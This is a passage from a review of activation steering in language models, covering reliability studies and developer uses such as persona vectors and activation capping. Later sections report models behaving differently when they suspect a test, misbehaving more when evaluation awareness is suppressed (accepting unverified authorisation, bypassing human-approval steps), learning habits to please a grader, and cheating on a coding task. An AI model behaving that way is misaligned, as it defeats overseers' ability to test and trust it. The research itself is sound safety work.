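To test whether the choice of prompts could explain why steering sometimes fails, Braun and colleagues computed each vector in seven ways, using different combinations of an instruction, five worked examples and an answer already filled in. The vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but none of the seven ways was clearly better than the others. With each one, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29 and 43 percent of questions.

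Two properties of the training activations were more informative. The first is whether the differences between individual positive and negative examples point the same way as their average. The second is how well the two groups separate along the line through their means:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2]

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two means along the line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. If the means are 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.25 give a d′ of 8, and the groups hardly overlap. Standard deviations of 2 give a d′ of 1, and if both groups are normally distributed, even the best dividing point puts about 31 percent of examples on the wrong side. Datasets with high agreement and good separation had larger steering effects and fewer reversed questions.

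A developer can calculate both numbers with little compute before steering anything, and use them as a first check. A low value is a good reason to abandon a vector, but a high one doesn't guarantee that the vector will steer well. On AxBench, linear classifiers separated texts with and without a concept almost perfectly, yet steering with their directions worked badly.

### Thirty-six models

Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both of their models. They concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, but two models are too few to establish this. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences between models.

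Two of the methods compress worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector that should let the model perform the task without any examples in its prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the operator adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is a recorded activation that replaces the model's own.

The table shows the percentage of model and task combinations in which each method recovered a given share of the accuracy that the model had with five examples in its prompt.

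| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90 percent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, tuned | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The tuned figures are generous because they take the best result over every layer, eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads. Even so, almost a quarter of combinations didn't recover half the accuracy. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, so settings that work on one model don't reliably work on another. These vectors make a model perform a task instead of giving its text an attribute, so they are only indirect evidence about controlling sentiment or toxicity.

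The third method, DoLa, changes only the next-token scores. It favours words whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges late in the network. The original DoLa paper tested only Llama models. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, DoLa raised accuracy from 26 to 32 percent on the first Llama model and by three points on Pythia. On the other eight models, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to five points. Poor transfer between models therefore isn't limited to methods that change activations.

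### Settings chosen in advance

Adjusting the steering strength for every test gives better results than choosing it once, as a developer has to. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours in four models with the strength chosen beforehand. Raj first chose the layer that changed behaviour the most, then a strength that kept the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested the vectors on new questions without changing any settings.

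The changes in behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the old and new questions. Staying within the accuracy limit was harder. With a 1-point limit, only 37.5 percent of the interventions both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. This rose to 72.7 percent with a 3-point limit and 76.8 percent with a 5-point limit.

The lowest figure partly reflects the strictness of the test, which required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. The smallest benchmark had 1,172 new questions. If steering changed 6 percent of the answers there, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, accuracy would be unchanged, but the interval would extend more than a point below zero and the intervention would fail. The results for the 3-point limit are therefore more informative.

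Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, also fixed the strength in advance, and then changed the prompts to imitate conditions in deployment. The changes included giving the model a role, relabelling the options from letters to numbers, adding a rule that might conflict with the steering, translating the questions into Chinese, and encoding them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. A method had to pass three gates:

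1. On ordinary prompts, the average probability of the wanted answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. There are also requirements for accuracy and consistency.
2. Accuracy on general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 percentage points.
3. Under the worst change of prompt, the wanted answer must keep at least 80 percent of its original probability.

Ding and colleagues report results on all three gates for refusal, using mean-difference steering and ITI on four models. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the first gate, and only mean-difference steering on Gemma 7B passed the third.

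This failure is less decisive than it looks because the third gate depends heavily on Base64. With encoded questions, the wanted answer had a probability between 0.46 and 0.51 for both methods on all four models, about what guessing between two options would give. These small, older models may have been unable to read the questions. The stress tables don't include scores for the unsteered models, so it is impossible to tell whether the steering failed or the models couldn't decode the text.

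The thresholds make this worse. A method must score at least 0.70 to pass the first gate, so if the model is reduced to guessing, the method keeps at most 71 percent of its score and fails the third gate. The one robust result came from Gemma, where the vector had little control to begin with. Its original score was only 0.58, so it kept 83 percent of that score when it fell to 0.48, which was enough to pass.

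Milder changes hurt performance much less. Roles and numbered options changed the refusal scores by between −0.05 and +0.13. Computing the mean-difference vector from a tenth of the data changed its scores by at most 0.03. The added rule had a larger effect on some models, lowering the score for mean-difference steering from 0.77 to 0.63 on Llama 2 7B but leaving it unchanged on the 13B version. Ding and colleagues also report large falls for hallucination on Llama 2 7B. These falls are doubtful because all 15 original scores are identical to those for corrigibility, which suggests a copying error.

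### New writing tasks and several vectors at once

Transfer is easier to judge for style, because most readers can tell whether a text rhymes or uses bullet points. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested 36 writing preferences on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026). They computed a vector for each preference from answers to short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They then chose the layer and strength that expressed the preference most clearly while keeping coherence to at least 75 out of 100 where possible.

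Steering worked well in both models for bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the least successful. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and that models already tend to produce. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but the steering vector acts on every token.

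They then used the same vectors for summaries and emails. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries, but tweet style became much stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, since a different LLM judge rated the new tasks on a different scale. But this difference in scoring alone can't easily explain why some traits gained and others lost so much.

Users often want more than one trait, so Subbiah and colleagues also combined vectors. The table shows average results for pairs of traits on the original questions. In the first method, they removed any part of the second vector that pointed along the first. In the other two, they scaled the vectors to equal length and averaged them.

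| Model and method | Trait expression | Change from one vector | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, overlap removed | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, average at layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen, average at layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama, overlap removed | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama, average at layer 16 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama, average at layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

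Every combination weakened the traits by at least 15 points. With four traits on the summary and email tasks, most methods produced text that barely showed them.

For the averaging methods, dilution probably explains part of the loss. If two vectors of length 1 are at right angles, their average has a length of 0.71 and contains each one at half strength. With four such vectors, the average has a length of 0.5 and contains each at quarter strength. Subbiah and colleagues kept the multiplier fixed as they added traits, so the overall steering became weaker. This would also explain why coherence rose as they added vectors. Raising the multiplier might restore some of the traits but reduce coherence by an amount they didn't measure. They also didn't test a prompt that asked for all the traits, which is what most users would try first.

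### How much a meaningless direction can do

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the vector's intended meaning. For example, any large enough disturbance might make a model less likely to agree with a user. A fair test compares the vector with directions that lack that meaning but disturb the model equally.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran this test on a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. They adjusted the strength of every direction so that it changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, then measured how far each one moved the model towards the non-sycophantic answer on 128 questions. The real vector raised the difference in logits by 4.23. Ordinary random directions, which contain no information about sycophancy, raised it by an average of 1.12, about a quarter as much.

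They also used two stricter controls. One uses random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. The other takes the difference between the positive and negative example in each pair, flips its sign at random, and averages the results. The random signs are meant to remove the concept while keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

| Control, 320 directions each | Effect exceeded by 5 percent of directions | Directions that beat the real vector | Directions with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
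|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Signs shuffled | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The real vector clearly beat the first two controls on its average effect but narrowly missed the required significance level against the third, which shuffled the signs of the differences between paired examples. This miss counts less against the vector because shuffling the signs doesn't fully remove the concept. Suppose four pairs of examples have the differences (1, 0.2), (1, −0.1), (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.2), with an average of (1, 0). Reversing only the third gives an average of (0.5, −0.05), which is shorter but points in almost the same direction. Matching the strengths then makes up for the lost length. All four shuffled directions that beat the real vector were close to it in direction, with cosines above 0.8.

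This complicates the advice from Braun and colleagues. Steering is more reliable when the differences between examples agree, but shuffling the signs of those differences is then a poorer control. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the shuffled directions match the real vector.

Their results suggest that steering is more than noise. Reversing the vector changed the effect to −3.90, which a general disturbance wouldn't do, and Raj's vectors did substantially better than random and shuffled controls. The one-quarter figure comes from one behaviour, one layer and one model, so it may be quite different elsewhere. But it does mean that comparing a steered model only with the unsteered model can overstate what the concept contributes.

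In this test too, the average hid changes in the wrong direction, which were 1.5 or larger for at least seven of the 128 questions.

A further test suggests that a vector's effect can differ from its label. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was right and one in which the user was wrong. They tested two models, scoring each in two ways. In all four cases, the vector made the correct answer more likely when the user was wrong, but in three it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the model contradict the user, which would look like success in a test where the user was always wrong.

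### Choosing an answer and writing one

Most of the tests in this section ask a model to choose between two answers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, showed that this can be misleading. They steered Llama 2 7B towards corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose to authorise the change when given two options, but when it had to write its own answer, it said it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

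Multiple-choice tests favour steering in several ways. The options already describe the behaviour, so the model only has to select it. The vector often comes from activations at the answer letter, which is also where the test measures its effect. The answer is also a single letter, which is too short to stray from the intended behaviour partway through.

The usual score can also exaggerate a small change, because it is calculated only from the probabilities of the two answer letters. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 2 percent. If steering raises A to 4 percent and lowers B to 1 percent, the score for A rises from 50 to 80 percent. In ordinary use, the model would still write something other than A or B 95 percent of the time.

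Pres and colleagues propose testing steering on open-ended prompts, accounting for the model's probabilities, making scores comparable between behaviours, and including the unsteered model as a baseline. They measured how steering changed the probability of answers, written by GPT-4, that did or did not show each behaviour. ITI made truthful answers more likely and false ones less likely. The mean-difference vectors for corrigibility and for preferring immediate rewards made unwanted answers less likely but did not make the wanted ones more likely. Because GPT-4 wrote the answers, these results show the probability the steered model assigns to existing text, not what it would write.

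In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), GPT-4 rated free-text answers from models steered with several methods. Mean-difference vectors came first on most datasets, as they had in multiple choice, so the ranking of methods may carry over from multiple choice to free text better than the size of their effects. But this test computed new vectors from open-ended examples, so it doesn't show that a vector made from multiple-choice questions will work in free text.

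Later, Raj also found that steering effects transferred unevenly to open-ended writing. In SteerCheck, three people rated short free-form answers to prompts in which the user was right or wrong. When the user was wrong, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often, but the gain for Qwen3 14B was under 2 points and could easily have been chance. Qwen had been the only model in the forced-choice tests to improve when the user was wrong without getting worse when the user was right, so choosing between the two models on those results would have favored the one whose written answers barely changed.

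### Which failures the older methods share

The older methods also had transfer problems. DExperts and the fine-tuned sentiment models were trained on film reviews, but the main test used general web text, including news. Both had difficulty when the prompt's sentiment was the opposite of the target, and the fine-tuned models also drifted towards the topic of films.

DExperts probably avoided much of that drift because film vocabulary cancels out between its two small models, as it would in a mean-difference vector. Neither method can cancel a feature that regularly accompanies the attribute in the training data.

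Combining attributes is also difficult, since even Prior CTG often missed one of the two requested. Prompting is fragile too. Llama 2's sentiment score fell after two examples were added to the prompt.

Other problems affect steering more than the earlier methods. A steering vector has to be recomputed for each model, with a new layer and strength, while a classifier or expert can be reused on any model with the same vocabulary. Steering should also be more prone to reversed effects than FUDGE and DExperts, because those methods adapt their changes to each context. This is still a prediction, since none of these studies counted reversed inputs for FUDGE or DExperts. Running DExperts on the questions that Tan and colleagues used would test it.

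The gap between multiple choice and writing is mainly a problem with how researchers have tested steering. Researchers scored FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts on written continuations from the start, so the published results for those methods measure the task users care about, even if they have other faults.

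## How AI developers have used steering

How reliable steering must be depends on whether a developer uses it to test a model before release, to shape it during training, or to control it while the public uses it. A steering vector that has the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs would make a poor safeguard, but it can still help researchers understand a model.

### What each job requires

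In a pre-release test, the developer steers a copy of the model to learn about the original, and no user sees the output. A vector that works only on average may be good enough, because the developer is comparing averages. The test still needs control vectors, as in SteerCheck, to separate the effect of the concept from the effect of disturbing the model.

The developer adds a steering vector during training and removes it before release, so the effect has to last after the vector is gone. The developer can test the finished model like any other and discard it if the vector did harm.

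A standing safeguard has to meet a much higher standard. The developer needs to know how often it fails on real requests from users, in every language, and how much it harms ordinary answers. Rare failures take many tests to measure. If a safeguard passes all of *n* independent tests, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 200 tests the limit is 1.5 percent, and showing that the safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 tests. This also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers look for requests that the developer didn't test.

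### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early trial in which a developer steered its own commercial model. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and politics from a sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They added each feature at strengths from −20 to 20.

For all 29 features, steering strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy in a general knowledge test, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Steering within the range could still have other side effects. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. As in AxBench, the feature's name was a poor guide to what amplifying it would do.

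Steering with a political feature could also affect answers on other topics. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while the feature for immigration changed it by only 3.9 percent.

The most promising feature was "multiple perspectives and balance". At a strength of 5, it lowered the overall bias score by about 3 percent and the age bias score by 17 percent, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. However, all these tests were multiple choice. In a small preliminary comparison, prompts were also about as effective and selective as features. Anthropic concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes".

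*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Amplifying refusal features made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so the extra refusals can't explain the lower scores.

### Persona vectors after training and during it

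Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply mean-difference steering to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure uses the description to produce the contrasting responses. Subtracting the resulting persona vector from a model's activations can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Developers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along the vector.

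Steering during training uses the vector in the opposite direction. If a set of training texts would make a model flatter users more, the developer adds the flattery vector while the model trains on them. The vector already supplies much of the change in activations that training on the texts would otherwise produce, so gradient descent should build less of that change into the weights. Once the vector is removed after training, the model should flatter users less than if it had been trained without the vector.

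In a simplified case, the training texts require the activations to move from 0 to 3 along the flattery direction. Without steering during training, the weights learn the whole shift, and the developer has to subtract 3 at every token afterwards. If the developer adds 3 during training, the weights don't need to learn the shift, and the activations return to 0 when the developer removes the vector.

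Both approaches end at 0 in this example, but they have different drawbacks. Subtracting the vector after training requires no new training run, and the developer can change the vector's strength at any time. But the product then has to run with the vector, and side effects can appear in any answer. If the developer steers during training instead, the released model needs no intervention, but correcting a badly chosen strength means training again. In a real network, training on the texts may also increase flattery in ways the vector doesn't capture, or may adjust the weights to compensate for the vector, so the developer still has to test the finished model for flattery and lost capabilities.

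### Capping the assistant axis

Chatbots sometimes drift out of their usual character in long conversations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), whose team included Anthropic researchers, looked for a direction in models' activations that tracks this drift. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. The axis is the average activation for the model's normal assistant character minus the average across the other characters.

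In simulated conversations about coding, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, acts only when the activation *h* is too far from the assistant end. If *v* is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and τ is a threshold, the new activation is

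h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With a threshold of 5, an activation at 3 along the axis gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the method adds 2v and moves the activation to 5. An activation at 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0 and doesn't change. The cap is therefore a lower limit, despite its name. LiSeCo also intervenes only past a limit, but it uses a classifier's estimate to decide when.

Lu and colleagues applied the cap at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The cap reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a harmful character. Combined performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall.

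This is a much better trade-off than the bias features offered, but the protection is still far too weak for a standing safeguard. Without steering, such jailbreaks succeeded between 65 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. A 60 percent reduction would still leave success rates of about 26 to 35 percent. Lu and colleagues also used these scores to choose the layers and the threshold, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

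The cap probably affects many ordinary answers too. The threshold that worked best was close to the average position of normal assistant responses. If those responses are spread evenly around their average, the cap raises about half of them. The benchmark results suggest that these small changes do little harm, but four benchmarks can't rule out side effects like those found in broader tests.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026) found that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages. A model can drift a long way before the cap acts if normal responses in a language lie far above the English threshold, and the cap interferes with harmless text if they lie below it. A worldwide product would therefore need separate thresholds and tests for each language.

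### Suppressing the signs of a test

Developers' clearest use of steering has been in pre-release tests of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Fortune (2025) reported that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year and could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

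Anthropic used steering in the safety tests reported in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card. According to Tim Hua, the researchers steered the model with sparse autoencoder features and with vectors from contrasting prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one. The steered model mentioned being tested much less often and, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, misbehaved more in some cases.

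Later Claude models gave similar results. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggested that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in real conversations.

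Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives the fullest account. The two models share the same weights, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and is open to the public. The researchers subtracted three vectors related to evaluation awareness from Mythos 5, one at a time. They also tried five control vectors from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They steered at every layer, at a strength so low that it barely affected text quality.

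Only one vector had a clear effect on both measures. It came from the difference between prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed and prompts about one that doesn't. Subtracting it made Mythos 5 mention being tested significantly less often and misbehave significantly more. The misbehaviours that increased most were accepting claims of authorisation that the model couldn't verify and bypassing steps that required human approval. A second vector increased misbehaviour without significantly reducing mentions of being tested, and the third had no effect clearly different from those of the controls.

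The controls weaken the conclusion about misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that their effects on misbehaviour were "comparable or smaller" than that of the clearest vector, so some of the increase could come from disturbing the model. The drop in mentions of a test is better evidence that the vector's meaning mattered, since the controls didn't consistently change how often the model mentioned one. But the vector could have reduced both test awareness and general caution, without one causing the other.

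In the transcripts that changed most, the model often identified a problem in its written reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one. This fits the transcripts, though a vector that directly weakened refusals could produce the same pattern.

The experiment is somewhat reassuring because self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare with every vector, as did help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If the model had been hiding a strong tendency towards any of these only because it recognised the tests, suppressing that recognition might have revealed it. However, Anthropic's three measures of evaluation awareness agreed only weakly, so the vectors may have left some of that awareness intact.

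The results also can't show how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic chose 200 scenarios in which the model was especially likely to mention being tested, and many requests from ordinary users are very different from these.

### What steering revealed about training

Anthropic used the same method to study what Mythos 5 had learned in training. A language model had graded the answers in some coding tasks, and Mythos 5's activations showed signs that it expected a grader. The main evidence came from natural language autoencoders, which translate an activation into a written description. The researchers backed this up with vectors from short contrasting prompts, such as "The Assistant is writing code" with and without a mention of grading. They also tried sparse autoencoders, but couldn't measure grader awareness with them.

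Steering against similar vectors made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct, or announce that its answer followed the user's instructions. It also lowered the model's reward for its behaviour in those tasks. The code changed little, and the researchers saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

This seems a good use of steering, though steering is an imperfect tool. The vectors gave Anthropic evidence that the model had learned some of its habits to score well with a grader, and Anthropic could check that explanation by editing the training prompts. Making the prompts look more like real use also reduced the habits but only modestly reduced the signs of grader awareness, so grader awareness was probably only one of the causes.

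### From steering to reading activations

Anthropic's later documents put more weight on reading activations than on changing them. The model internals section of the September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on natural language autoencoders and reports no steering experiment. In one long simulated conversation with a dependent user, Mythos 5.1 behaved well and the conversation never mentioned a grader, but the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations referred to a graded exercise. The model's visible reasoning did not mention the possibility of a roleplay or consistency test until much later, and then only briefly.

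Such descriptions can show that a model represents a situation as a test, but not how it would behave if it did not. The blogger cheema (2026) makes this criticism of the card for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's automated reviewers found signs of test awareness that they could connect to a specific choice by the model, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But the card gives little indication of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. A controlled steering experiment on a random sample of the transcripts could help answer this.

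Prompting can test part of the same question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a coding task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and comes from one environment, but it suggests that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told it is being tested.

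A prompt does not risk damaging the model's activations, but it can only add information. If a model already treats a scenario as a test, telling it that the scenario is real may not change this and could even reinforce it. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested is therefore one of the few tasks for which steering has a clear advantage over prompting.

### A possible live safeguard

The clearest known disclosure of steering as a possible safeguard in a public product came with the release of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to the original system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic planned to limit the model's effectiveness when users asked for help developing frontier language models. It would do this "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without telling users. The wording leaves open which of these methods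 Anthropic used.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that after criticism from users, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. By June 11, the Anthropic card described a different system, in which a classifier sends such requests to an older Claude model. Users of Anthropic's own apps see a notice when this happens.

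Even if Anthropic did use steering vectors, this would be weak evidence that steering can keep a model honest or harmless. The safeguard was meant to make answers less useful, so lost accuracy, normally a side effect of steering, would have been the goal. Damaging a model's performance is much easier than correcting one behaviour while preserving the rest. The main risk was that the classifier would flag the wrong requests, and ordinary users would get worse answers without knowing it.

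Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more broadly that developers should make guarantees about how a model behaves in use as well as about what they train it to do. Tests of the weights alone would miss a vector that the developer adds later. Companies don't have to publish every detail of their safeguards, so other products may use steering even though their developers haven't disclosed it.
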